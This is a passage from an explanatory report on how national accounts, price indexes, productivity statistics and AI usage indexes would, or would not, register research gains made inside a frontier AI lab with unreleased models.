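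The labs could also consent to publication. If lab A alone agreed, the agency might be able to publish the $20 billion total, because lab A could estimate lab B's spending only to within 14%. But a lab willing to reveal its research budget can publish it directly, without waiting two years for a survey. Labs could also withhold consent in the years when their spending was most revealing. Company filings, which Highfill and colleagues suggest as a substitute source for some AI production, have the same problem unless securities law requires the disclosure.

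New questions would add the most information. NCSES could add a line for research computing and ask what share of it AI agents use, as an adoption survey also could. In 2010 it made a one-off addition, a section on how long research takes and how long the resulting products last, to help national accountants estimate how quickly R&D loses value. But Highfill and colleagues warn that new or changed government data collections would take many years to produce usable statistics on AI.

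Even then, the answers would be confidential. Title 13 limits their use to statistics, so the Census Bureau could not pass a lab's form to officials responsible for AI safety. Those officials would have to collect the same information under a different law.

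## How does GDP record a model that a company builds and uses itself?

The research spending that companies report to the BERD Survey also feeds into gross domestic product (GDP). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, counts most of it as investment, meaning spending on an asset that will help a firm produce things for more than a year. National accountants call it own-account investment when a firm makes the asset for its own use, as a frontier lab does with an unreleased model. Nobody buys the model, so it has no price, and BEA values the work at what it cost. A lab that learns to get twice as much research out of the same budget therefore adds no more to GDP in current dollars than before.

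### One application, bought or made in-house

Highfill and colleagues illustrate BEA's rules with a telecommunications company that wants an AI application for customer service. If the company pays a software design firm $100 for it, BEA records $100 of investment in software, and GDP rises by $100. On the income side of the accounts, $60 goes to employees of the design firm and its suppliers, and $40 is gross operating surplus, the income left after paying staff and before subtracting depreciation.

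The company could also develop the AI with its own staff and build the application around it. BEA would record $50 of R&D investment for the AI and $50 of own-account software investment for the application, so GDP would again rise by $100. This time the whole $100 would appear as the company's surplus, although no customer has paid for the AI or the application. The accounts already counted the staff's wages as a cost of running a telephone business, so recording the assets they produced raises the company's output without raising its costs.

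The two totals match only because the example assumes they do. Suppose better coding tools halve the cost of making the application. A design firm that can still charge $100 for it adds $100 to GDP and keeps a larger profit. The telecommunications company that makes an equally good application in-house adds only $50.

In another example, a design firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the software it writes for $100. Because the licence is so short, BEA treats the $25 as an intermediate input, something a firm uses up in making another product. It credits $25 of the final $100 to the AI provider and $75 to the design firm. Highfill and colleagues warn against reading the $25 as the value of the AI, since the tool may have saved the design firm much more. Any such saving ends up in the firm's surplus, where statisticians can't separate it from other profit. When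 a lab's engineers use their own unreleased model to write code, there is also no licence fee to record.

### Adding up the costs

The sum-of-costs method values an own-account asset as

pay for the time staff spent on it + other inputs + capital costs

Capital costs consist of the depreciation of the equipment that staff used and a return on the money tied up in it. Singh (2025), summarising the latest international standard, includes that return among the costs of producing data. A simpler version of the method replaces capital costs with a percentage markup.

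According to BEA's *NIPA Handbook*, the manual for the US national income and product accounts, the agency uses employment and wage data to estimate what firms spend building their own software, instead of asking the firms. It multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in selected industries by their average wage, then halves the result because it assumes they spend about half their time creating or substantially improving software for their employer. It subtracts the wages that design firms pay for writing custom software, because sales of that software already count as investment. Finally, it adds employee benefits, other inputs and capital costs, partly by applying typical ratios of these costs to pay.

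The national figure was $97.4 billion in 2024, up from $93.0 billion in 2023 and $75.3 billion in 2020, according to *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, a BEA data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on FRED.

This method suits an economy in which people write the software. If an industry employs 10,000 programmers at $150,000 each, their wages come to $1.5 billion, and BEA counts $750 million of that before adding other costs. If coding agents replaced a quarter of the programmers and pay per programmer stayed the same, BEA's estimate for the industry would fall by a quarter, even if the industry produced more software. The agents would need computing power, but BEA would include that cost only when it updated its ratio of other inputs to pay. It derives that ratio mainly from the Economic Census, which takes place every five years. In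 the meantime, BEA projects the quarterly figures from employment in four computer-related industries, so layoffs of programmers would reduce measured software investment almost at once.

R&D estimates rest on better data, because BEA starts with the spending that companies report in official surveys, which includes a lab's spending on computing. BEA makes several adjustments, such as replacing reported depreciation with its own estimate of capital costs. But survey results arrive late, so BEA projects business R&D for the most recent year from industry receipts and the financial statements of publicly traded companies. It bases its first estimate for each quarter on a judgement about the trend. A lab that does not publish accounts has no direct effect on these early figures.

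### A lab's budget in the accounts

The same rules, applied to the main things a frontier lab pays for, give the following entries.

| Item | Treatment in GDP |
|---|---|
| Pay of researchers and engineers | A cost of R&D or own-account software, so part of the lab's investment |
| Rented computing for research | An intermediate input whose cost becomes part of the value of the R&D |
| The lab's own chips | Investment in equipment when the lab buys them, then a capital cost of R&D each year |
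| A training run | No entry of its own; the staff time, computing and electricity are costs of R&D |
| A finished model that serves customers | Subscriptions count as sales, and running costs as costs of the service |
| A finished model that helps researchers | Running costs count as costs of R&D; the help has no entry |

Suppose a lab's research costs $10 billion a year: $3 billion in pay, $5 billion in rented computing and $2 billion in capital costs for its own chips. BEA would record $10 billion of R&D investment. The lab would account for $5 billion of the addition to GDP, because it bought the other $5 billion in computing from a cloud company. That company and its suppliers would account for the rest, if they were all in the United States.

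The purchase of the lab's own chips also counts as investment, so the chips enter the accounts once as equipment and again, year by year, as part of the cost of research. GDP includes both by design because it is a "gross" measure, which does not subtract the wearing out of old equipment. If the chips came from abroad, BEA would subtract their cost as imports, and buying them would add nothing to GDP.

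None of the entries depends on whether the research worked. The accounts also have no separate category for AI. Highfill and colleagues do not regard AI as a type of asset, because spending on it already appears under R&D, software or equipment.

It can be hard to decide whether a lab's work is R&D or software. BEA counts software as R&D if a company develops it to sell copies or build it into other products, and as own-account software if the company develops it to run its own business. This rule is easy to apply to a word processor or a payroll system, but a language model can fit both categories. A lab may license the model to other companies, sell access to it without providing a copy, and use it for its own research, all at the same time.

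R&D and own-account software can also overlap. A lab engineer who improves the code for training new models is doing R&D, and the lab reports the salary as R&D spending. The same engineer appears as a programmer in the employment statistics that BEA uses to estimate own-account software. *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D* (Robbins, Belay and colleagues, 2012), a BEA paper on how to adjust research spending for inflation, found "substantial overlap" between software R&D and own-account software. BEA counts part of the cost twice if its exclusions miss some of that overlap, and leaves part of it out if they remove too much. Either error would change the amount of investment recorded, but that amount would still not depend on what the engineer achieved.

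### Twice the research for $10 billion

Suppose the lab's $10 billion produces 100 equally useful research results in one year. The next year, its researchers have a much better internal model and produce 200 such results for another $10 billion. BEA records $10 billion of investment in both years. A 10% markup would make the figure $11 billion in both years.

The lab could instead save money by cutting pay from $3 billion to $1 billion and keeping its computing budget unchanged. It would then spend $8 billion and, at the new rate, get 160 results. Recorded investment would fall by 20% in a year when research output rose by 60%.

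Statisticians have good reasons to use costs anyway. Most business research is never sold, and its results are rarely comparable with one another. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that research spending produces both valuable knowledge and "complete flops", and describe the spending figures as broad averages. Across thousands of companies the successes and failures may roughly balance out, and companies would not keep paying for research that they expected to be worth less than it cost. Cost is therefore a reasonable guide to the value of all business research over many years, but a poor guide for one company whose research has suddenly become much more productive.

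The gain might still show up as higher investment, because a company that gets twice as much research from each dollar has a reason to raise its budget above $10 billion. But, as in the R&D survey, higher spending can also come from more expensive chips or failed training runs.

BEA values films, television programmes, books and music by what they will earn, because it lacks good data on what they cost to make. It estimates their future revenue, subtracts selling costs and discounts future income at 7% a year after inflation. A successful film therefore counts for more than a failure with the same budget. If BEA valued AI models this way, better models would count for more, but only once they had customers. BEA records the investment in a film in the year of release, so under the same procedure a model would count for nothing until its release, however much the lab had already used it for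 research.

### Do the price indexes allow for better research?

GDP growth figures normally refer to real GDP, from which BEA has removed the effect of price changes. BEA calculates real investment by dividing spending by a price index, which could in principle solve the problem. In the example, a research result costs $100 million in the first year and $50 million in the second. An index that followed this price would fall by half, so $10 billion of spending in the second year would count as $20 billion of real investment at first-year prices.

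BEA cannot observe the price of a research result, so Robbins and colleagues estimate it from

growth in the price of R&D = growth in the cost of inputs − growth in research productivity

Inputs include scientists' wages, materials and the use of equipment. Without an adjustment for productivity, an index would assume that an hour of research always yields the same amount of knowledge. But nobody regularly measures research productivity across the economy. Robbins and colleagues considered using figures for similar work, such as engineering services or medical laboratories, but found that the choice of industry would have a large and possibly arbitrary effect. They settled on multifactor productivity, the output growth not explained by growth in measured inputs, for all private businesses outside farming. They call this a "second best" solution.

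BEA's R&D price indexes allow for productivity growth at roughly the rate of the whole economy. Between 1998 and 2007, R&D input costs rose by 2.7% a year and the adjusted price index by 1.2%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the lab's wages and computing prices stayed the same and BEA applied an adjustment of that size, the price index would fall by 1.5% a year.

| | First year | Second year, same budget | Second year, less pay |
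|---|---|---|---|
| Research results | 100 | 200 | 160 |
| Recorded investment | $10 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Real investment with a 1.5% fall in the index | $10 billion | $10.15 billion | $8.12 billion |
| Real investment if the index followed the price of a result | $10 billion | $20 billion | $16 billion |

For own-account software, and for R&D by software publishers and design firms, BEA uses a different index, which averages the price of packaged software with a productivity-adjusted index of programmers' wages and other costs. FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* shows the own-account software index falling from 95.9 in 2019 to 89.8 in 2023, or about 1.6% a year. Using this index for the lab would make almost no difference to the result.

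The official price index for software may fall too slowly. It fell by 1.8% a year between 2007 and 2022. *Enterprise information and communications technology software pricing and developer productivity measurement* (Fleming, 2024) estimates that the price of software that businesses write or commission fell 4.4 percentage points a year faster than that, which would make the true decline about 6% a year. Even with that correction, the lab's real investment in the second year would be about $10.7 billion, far below $20 billion.

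Evidence on research productivity is also contradictory. Robbins and colleagues cite a study that models the creation of knowledge in the United Kingdom and finds R&D prices falling by 7.5% a year over more than two decades, which implies rapid gains. They also cite counts of new drugs per dollar of research, which suggest that pharmaceutical research became less productive. Robbins and colleagues advise caution about their own pharmaceutical figures because a single adjustment for every industry can overstate progress in one and understate it in another. It would understate progress at a frontier lab in the middle of a large gain.

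An older BEA approach estimated the price of research from the prices of the products that research-intensive industries sell. If computer chips became much cheaper for a given performance, the price of the research behind them also fell in the accounts. Robbins and colleagues calculate that real R&D investment in semiconductors grew by 9.0% a year between 1998 and 2007 when measured with product prices, 7.5% with productivity-adjusted costs and 4.8% with costs alone. Product prices might eventually reflect a lab's gain, when the lab cuts the price of its AI services or offers a better model for the same price, but they could not reflect it while the model was still unreleased.

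Even if BEA found the right index for this one lab, real investment would be $10 billion higher in an economy that produces about $30 trillion a year. That would add 0.03 percentage points to GDP growth, too little to notice in a figure that BEA publishes to one decimal place. Readers could see the change only if BEA published the lab's figure separately, which confidentiality rules make unlikely.

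### What the 2025 standard changes

Countries base their accounts on the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international standard. The United States still follows the 2008 version. *System of National Accounts 2025*, a June 2025 resolution of the UN Economic and Social Council, describes the new version as an update for developments such as globalisation and digitalisation. The United Nations says the new version keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 one.

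The biggest change for technology companies concerns data. Under the 2008 standard, a firm that buys a database has made an investment, while a firm that compiles the same database for itself has merely incurred an expense. The 2025 standard treats both as investment. Santiago Calderón describes how BEA plans to value data that organisations produce for their own use in *Toward Economics Statistics On* (2026). The formula is another sum of costs:

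investment = *α* × the sum, over all occupations, of (*τ* × *W* × *E*)

*E* is the number of employees in an occupation, *W* is their average wage, and *τ* is the share of their time spent producing data assets. BEA estimates that share mainly from the skills that employers list in job advertisements. It is 90% for data entry keyers, 60% for database administrators, 40% for data scientists and 10% for software developers. The factor *α* scales up pay to cover computers, electricity and other costs, based on the cost structure of two computing industries.

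By this calculation, American organisations invested $875 billion in their own data in 2024, about nine times as much as in own-account software. Including it in GDP would have raised measured growth by an average of 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024, according to BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*.

Counting data as investment will barely affect the $10 billion example. A lab collects and cleans text for training, but Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, explain that the new category leaves out data for R&D. BEA already counts the cost of that work as research, so it avoids counting it twice by reducing the share of working time it attributes to producing data. If workers in an occupation spend 40% of their time producing data assets, and 20% of them mainly do R&D, BEA lowers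 the 40% to 32%. The new category might include customer records that a lab organises for long-term use, for example, but not the research data behind its next model.

The new category also has the old problem with productivity. Santiago Calderón's formula keeps each occupation's time share the same from year to year, so recorded investment would not change if AI helped data scientists produce twice as many datasets for the same pay. It would fall if AI replaced data entry keyers.

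The price index for data does subtract productivity growth, for data processing and computer systems design rather than the whole economy, but it uses a five-year average. If productivity in both industries doubled in a single year while wages and other input prices stayed the same, the index would fall by only about 13% that year, and the rest of the gain would take four more years to appear. A gain at one lab would have to raise the measured productivity of an entire industry before it affected the index.

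The 2025 standard also makes AI more visible. *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, an International Monetary Fund presentation by Strassner, lists the recommendations that experts endorsed. The recommendations define AI as a computer program operating a system that can recognise, reason, communicate and predict in ways that simulate human abilities. They also add an "of which" line for AI under computer software, so that a country can report how much of its software investment is AI. The UN Statistics Division proposed further wording to explain that generative AI creates new content.

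American accounts have nothing like this line yet. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) reports that the tables behind GDP have no product category for AI alone, although they are detailed enough to have three for powered circular saw blades. An AI line under software might leave out much of what a lab does, because BEA records the development of software for sale as R&D. Even if BEA solved that problem and published the lab's figure, readers would see $10 billion of AI investment in each of the two years.

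The UN has set 2029–2030 as the target for countries to adopt the new standard. BEA published its experimental estimates for data in March 2026 to prepare for the change and collect comments. It has not yet added these estimates to GDP.

To change the result of the example, BEA would need a price index based on what the research achieves. It could track how much a lab must spend to reach a fixed score on a set of difficult tasks. If that cost fell from $1 billion to $500 million, the index would halve and real investment would double. BEA already adjusts the price of packaged software for quality, which it can do because the packages are on the market and can be compared. For an unreleased model, the lab would have to supply both the test scores and the costs.

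## Would productivity figures or separate accounts for AI show the gain?

If a lab gets twice as much research from the same $10 billion, its productivity doubles but its spending stays the same. Productivity statistics compare output with inputs, so in principle they could show the gain that spending figures miss. But statisticians would first have to measure the extra research, and one small sector's gain is easily lost in a national average. Separate accounts for AI would solve the second problem, and two economists have already produced estimates for such an account.

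### What productivity statistics measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP), which statisticians used to call multifactor productivity, is the unexplained remainder in the growth-accounting identity:

output growth = (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labour's share of income × labour growth) + TFP growth

BEA (2026) estimates that US output grew by 2.68% a year from 2021 to 2024. Capital contributed 0.95 percentage points of that growth, labour 1.13 and TFP the remaining 0.60. These estimates come from industry accounts compiled with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and updated in April 2026.

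A data centre counts as capital, so if it lets the same workers produce more, labour productivity rises but growth accounting attributes the increase to capital. TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra capital and labour would account for. TFP is therefore the better measure of a research gain, but its figures take much longer to appear. BLS publishes labour productivity every quarter and TFP once a year, and the industry accounts of April 2026 end with 2024.

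BLS also does not measure AI as a separate input. It captures AI use only implicitly, as part of the software that businesses use in production (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026, *AI and the rise of software investment*).

### A sector with sales of 0.2% of GDP

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 how much a sector's productivity growth adds to that of the whole economy:

contribution to aggregate TFP growth = (sector's sales / GDP) × sector's own TFP growth

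The rule bases its weights on sales rather than value added because a more efficient chip maker saves resources on every chip, including those that other firms build into their products. BEA uses the same weights in its industry accounts. The weights add up to more than 100% because firms make many of their sales to other firms.

If an AI sector with sales of 0.2% of GDP, or about $60 billion a year, doubles its productivity in a year, aggregate TFP rises by 0.2% × 100%, or 0.2 percentage points. A 10% gain would add 0.02 points. Hulten derived this formula for small changes in an economy with competitive markets, so it gives only a rough estimate for a doubling.

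Ordinary revisions to productivity growth are larger than the whole effect of the sector's doubling. In November 2026, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1%. On 8 December, its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure by 0.3 points, to 2.4%. BLS also revised the quarter's annualized growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, mostly because it had better data on output. If the sector's gain arrived evenly over the year, it would add only 0.2 points to that rate.

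BLS also revises its figures for earlier quarters. In March 2026, it raised its estimate of productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2%. It must have lowered that estimate since, because in December it called 4.9% the highest rate since 2020.

The official figures would probably not include the full 0.2 points. "Sales" in the rule includes assets a firm makes for itself, which BEA values at cost. If half of the AI sector's output is its own research, and only that research becomes twice as productive, the true contribution is 0.1 points. But BEA's price indexes allow for research productivity growth of only about 1.5% a year, so the recorded contribution would be 0.1% × 1.5%, or 0.0015 points.

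Small sectors can still add noticeably to total productivity growth, though. According to BEA's industry accounts, makers of computers and electronic products accounted for about 1.5% of value added between 1997 and 2024 but produced more than a quarter of all TFP growth, or 0.17 percentage points a year. Their gains showed up in the statistics because they sold their products and official price indexes for computers adjust for better performance, and the gains continued for decades. To contribute as much, a sector with sales of 0.2% of GDP would have to raise its measured productivity by about 85% every year.

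### The productivity J-curve

AI's users account for far more of the economy than its developers do. If industries with sales of 20% of GDP used a better model to raise their productivity by 5%, aggregate TFP would rise by 1%. Statisticians could see a change that large, but only after the lab had released the model and its customers had learned to use it, and measured productivity might fall before it rose.

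*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why productivity figures can mislead while firms adopt a major new technology. To benefit from it, firms have to train staff, reorganise work and develop new procedures. The national accounts mostly do not record these investments. At first, firms use labour and capital to make them without producing more measured output, so productivity looks worse than it is. Later, the resulting know-how helps produce goods that statisticians count, but it is missing from the measured inputs, so productivity growth looks better than it is. Plotted over time, the error first dips and then rises, like a J.

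A law firm that bills $100 million a year might spend a tenth of its lawyers' time learning an AI tool and reorganising its case files. It bills $90 million that year for the same hours, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year everyone returns to casework, and the firm bills $115 million. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although part of that increase is a return on the previous year's unrecorded investment.

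Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting unrecorded investments connected with computer hardware and software would raise US TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above its official level. There is some evidence of a similar pattern with AI. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a Census Bureau presentation by Jarmin, cites research that found a J-curve in AI adoption and productivity in US manufacturing.

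A dip in productivity is hard to interpret because a firm preparing for a large gain can have the same figures as one that has wasted its money.

A frontier lab's research does count as investment, so productivity need not fall while the lab develops a model. But if the model is worth far more than it cost, recorded investment and capital both omit the excess. When customers start paying for the model, sales grow by more than the recorded capital can explain, and the difference appears as TFP growth, perhaps a year or two after the research that caused it.

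### Why nobody could trace a later rise

The same rise in TFP growth could have several explanations. Suppose TFP growth rises by half a point in 2029. One lab may have made a breakthrough in 2026 and released a model in 2027, and its customers may have taken two years to reorganise around it. Alternatively, several labs may have improved steadily while their customers finally learned to use models from 2025. Or firms may have finished retraining their staff and gone back to producing measured output.

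The calculation cannot distinguish them because TFP is a remainder. According to BLS (2025), it reflects technological change, changes in how firms organise production and other efficiency gains. It also includes errors in measuring everything else. For instance, BEA warns that apparent gains in real estate may come from inconsistent housing prices, and economists still disagree about whether the long decline in construction productivity is real.

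Even if analysts could link a rise in customers' productivity to a particular model, they would not know how the lab had made the model. A team using AI agents for six months and a larger team working without them for two years could produce equally useful models, and customers' productivity would be the same.

### The evidence up to late 2026

Labour productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to BLS's December release. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Carollo and colleagues judge that the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has so far been small, though they think large and lasting effects are likely.

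Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) had not sped up by 2024. TFP grew 0.60% a year from 2021, slightly less than the 0.66% a year of the preceding 24 years. The contribution of R&D capital rose from 0.12 to 0.24 percentage points, and that of software from 0.19 to 0.29. These figures fit heavy investment in technology, but they do not separate AI from other software and research.

Differences between industries look more promising. BEA classified 11 industries as AI-intensive because their firms reported the most AI use in Census Bureau surveys. Nine of them had faster TFP growth than the whole economy from 2021 to 2024, though BEA does not claim that AI caused the faster growth. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found in their main model that AI raises productivity and saves inputs. The results were less robust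 when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

None of this is evidence for or against a gain inside a lab. The industries are AI-intensive because many of their firms use AI, and some, such as film and sound recording, have little to do with developing it.

### An island where AI is the whole economy

In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey avoid the problem of size by treating AI as an economy of its own. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but this paper was not part of his work there. They imagine that every American data centre and AI research lab is on an island that imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. The island's "AI GDP" is the value of its final output minus the value of those imports.

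The estimate starts with projections of the electricity that AI data centres use. Combined with the mix of chips and the power each type draws, these projections give the number of hours the chips ran. Multiplying those hours by each chip type's rental price gives $219 billion of computing in 2025, up from $90 billion in 2024 and $37 billion in 2023.

Next, they divide the computing between inference, which produces answers for users, and the training and research that produce new models. Hardly any data exist on this split, so they assume each gets half. They count training and research as investment in "model capital", valued at the price of the computing. For inference they add a 50% markup, because AI companies charge more for their services than the computing costs.

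| Item | 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.58 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.38 |
| Minus data-centre labour | 0.38 |
| Minus electricity | 11.90 |
| Minus labour for AI services | 10.96 |
| AI GDP | 250.72 |

The total is about the same as the revenue of US passenger airlines. It isn't AI's share of US GDP, because ordinary accounts treat much of this output as an input to other products. The island imports its chips, so buying them adds nothing to AI GDP at first. The chips count later, through the computing they provide.

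### From 145% growth to more than 2,000%

AI GDP in current dollars grew by about 145% in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey get growth above 2,000% by adjusting for quality, much as statisticians do for computers. The blog Conversable Economist gives the example of the US consumer price index for computers, which fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018. A computer with the features of a 2005 model had become that much cheaper, but shoppers did not pay three quarters less for the computers they bought.

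For inference, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. They group the models into tiers by benchmark performance and track the cheapest one in each tier. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. But the models' answers grew longer, using about 2.2 times as many tokens each year on benchmark questions. Dividing 35 by 2.2 leaves a gain of about 16-fold a year.

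For training and research, they use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. It implies that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about 65% a year, so each unit of computing achieves about 2.9 times as much as it did a year earlier.

| | Inference | Training and research |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the adjustment, 2025 | Spending: 2.4 times | Physical computing capacity: 3.1 times |
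| Yearly gain in quality or efficiency | 16 times | 2.9 times |
| Reported growth after the adjustment | 3,754% | 788% |

Assuming each activity gets half of the computing, overall growth is the average of the two rates, 2,271%. The result depends on that split. With a quarter of the computing in inference, the same method would give about 1,530%, and with three quarters, about 3,010%.

Real AI GDP grew even faster, by 2,658%, because the imports subtracted from output grew more slowly than output did. At 2023 prices, it reached $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the US economy produces. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody in 2023 would have paid $31 trillion for what AI systems produced in 2025.

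### What AI GDP could show about an unreleased model

Korinek and McKelvey's estimates do include some of what happens inside labs. An internal experiment uses electricity whether or not the resulting model has customers, so their method should count its computing. If all labs together greatly expanded their research, total computing would rise. The estimates would not show that research was the reason, because Korinek and McKelvey assign half of the total to research regardless of what the labs do.

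The accounts are less able to show how well the labs use that computing. The adjustment for inference is based on models for sale on OpenRouter, so an unreleased model cannot affect it. Even the release of a far better model has no immediate effect, because a new performance tier enters the price index only in the month after it first appears. From then on, the index records how quickly that tier gets cheaper. This is sensible for a price index, but it means reaching a new level of capability does not itself count as growth.

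The adjustment for training and research seems closer to the question because it concerns how efficiently labs develop models, but it relies on an estimate published in 2024, which can't include anything a lab discovered in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey apply the same rate to both years, which is why quality-adjusted training grew by almost the same amount in each, 782% and 788%. If a lab's unreleased models had helped it find techniques that made its computing ten times as effective in 2025, instead of 2.9 times, its true training output would have grown about 31-fold, but the adjustment would still have shown about ninefold growth.

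The accounts don't separately record the labs' use of AI in their own research either. Korinek and McKelvey write that it "remains on the island". It contributes to the final product but doesn't count as an export, like flour that a bakery mills for its own bread. A thousand useful experiments run by an AI agent add the same amount to the accounts as a thousand useless ones if they use the same amount of computing.

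After release, a gain could enter the index through lower prices, but prices could also fall because labs accept smaller profits. Korinek and McKelvey assume that profit margins on inference stayed roughly stable and acknowledge that they have little information about them. If labs cut prices to win customers, the discount would appear in the index as technical progress.

### Capacity or realised output?

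The most common objection to the growth figures is that they measure what AI could produce rather than what people gain from it. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of the paper, calls this difference the "Capacity–Realization Gap". It argues that growth of 2,000% or more signals productive capacity, not ordinary GDP or welfare, and proposes publishing such estimates with ranges that show how much they depend on their assumptions. Conversable Economist makes the related point that extra speed and power may matter little to buyers beyond a certain level, so a twentyfold rise in adjusted output need not be worth twenty times as much to them.

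Korinek and McKelvey concede much of this. They describe their figures as capturing the potential for rapid economic impact and call the link between benchmarks and usefulness uncertain. Users may also choose a more powerful model than a simple task needs. As an upper bound, they calculate that the improvement would have boosted real US GDP by about 4 percentage points in 2025 if all of it had passed into final output. They do not claim that mismeasured AI has already had a large effect on the headline figures.

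They maintain that the sector is growing extraordinarily fast even if they have overstated the improvement in quality. That is hard to dispute, since spending on computing grew by 142% in 2025 without any quality adjustment. They also explain that the improvement barely shows up in GDP because prices for a given level of quality fall almost as fast as output rises, so revenue grows much more slowly than capability. Falling prices also limit AI's weight in Hulten's rule, because that weight depends on sales.

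Korinek and McKelvey expect this to change if AI becomes a close substitute for human workers. Better chips and free internet services needed people's time to be useful, which limited how much they could add to the economy. AI that could do the work itself would not have that limit, and its price might stop falling so quickly. Growth in AI capacity could then show up in GDP, perhaps abruptly.

Measuring capacity helps someone trying to detect progress inside a lab, because a more capable model matters even before it has done anything useful for a customer. But Korinek and McKelvey measure the quality of that capacity with released models and past research.

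### The official accounts to come

Statistical agencies plan to measure AI with satellite accounts, which gather data on one theme from across the national accounts. Highfill and colleagues describe how BEA would build one. It would choose the relevant products from the thousands in its supply and use tables, estimate how much of each is AI, and calculate what those products contribute to GDP and employment in each industry. BEA has done this for the digital economy, which it put at 10.0% of GDP in 2022, still the latest year listed on its *Digital Economy* page.

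BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced in June that the agency would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. The statistics would cover production through activities such as building data centres, developing algorithms and using energy. In the autumn, BEA still listed the release as a plan, but now used the name "SI economy" because of the executive order on "super intelligence".

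The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is developing a similar "thematic account". Its paper *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, lists residency and economic ownership among the problems the ONS still has to solve. Google DeepMind, which does research in London but has an American parent, is an obvious example.

Both agencies intend to follow the usual accounting principles, so their accounts could show how much the AI sector spends, sells and invests. That would improve on figures scattered across industries, but the accounts would normally still value a lab's own research at what it cost to produce. Highfill and colleagues also suggest tracking trends in AI software through the employment and pay of data scientists and similar occupations. That indicator could fall if AI agents took over their work.

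Brookings, a think tank in Washington, proposes an index that would combine surveys with usage records from AI providers to track AI adoption by sector and region. It could be updated faster than the national accounts. Providers already hold detailed records of what their customers do, but the index would cover their own researchers' use of unreleased models only if it required labs to report it.

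## What do counts of users, tokens and subscriptions leave out?

Some AI providers publish usage figures from their own records, and so do companies that observe AI use through payments or web traffic. These figures often show how much people use AI and what for, and they don't depend on how a firm understands a survey question. But nearly all of them cover only customers' use of released products. OpenAI has published one comparison that includes its own staff, who use some of its tools far more than its customers do.

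### Payments, visits, tokens and conversations

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a US business as an AI adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), put the rate at 56.8% for October 2026. That is more than twice the Census Bureau's rate, partly because the sample consists of Ramp's customers (more than 85,000 businesses, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Payments are also an imperfect sign of use. Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features inside other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026), and a firm may pay for a subscription its staff rarely use (Benaich, 2026).

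Microsoft estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with diagnostic data from Windows users who have not opted out of sharing it. If 30% of these users visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and half the population has a computer, about 15% of people use AI on a computer. If phones carry as much web traffic as computers, 15% use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues assume that computer and phone use are independent, so 2.25% of people do both, and counting them once gives an estimate of 27.75%. The worldwide estimate rose from 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 18.8% in the second, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

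For *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI ranks its business customers each month by output tokens (the text its models write) per active user. In June 2026, firms in the top 10% generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as firms near the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI calls the top group "frontier firms", but they are heavy customers, not frontier labs. It also describes them as pulling away from the rest, but it redoes the ranking every month, so the top firms in June may not be the same as in January.

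The Anthropic Economic Index samples conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) draws on Anthropic's chat service, the coding agent Claude Code, the office agent Cowork, and the API, which connects other companies' software to Claude. It found that 93% of chat and Cowork conversations produced something the user could take away, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%).

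| Measure | Population | Unit counted | Latest result | The provider's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp AI Index | US businesses that use Ramp | Businesses that paid for AI in the month | 56.8% (October 2026) | A lab makes no payment for using its own model |
| Microsoft's AI User Share | People aged 15 to 64 worldwide | People who used a generative AI product | 18.8% (second quarter of 2026) | The method does not remove them, but it covers only public sites |
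| OpenAI's Enterprise Signals | OpenAI's business customers | Output tokens per active user | 8.3 times as many at heavy users as at typical firms (June 2026) | OpenAI reports them separately |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Users of Claude's apps and API | Conversations | 93% of chat and Cowork conversations produced an output (June 2026 edition) | Anthropic does not state in the main text whether it excludes them |

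### What the records add to surveys

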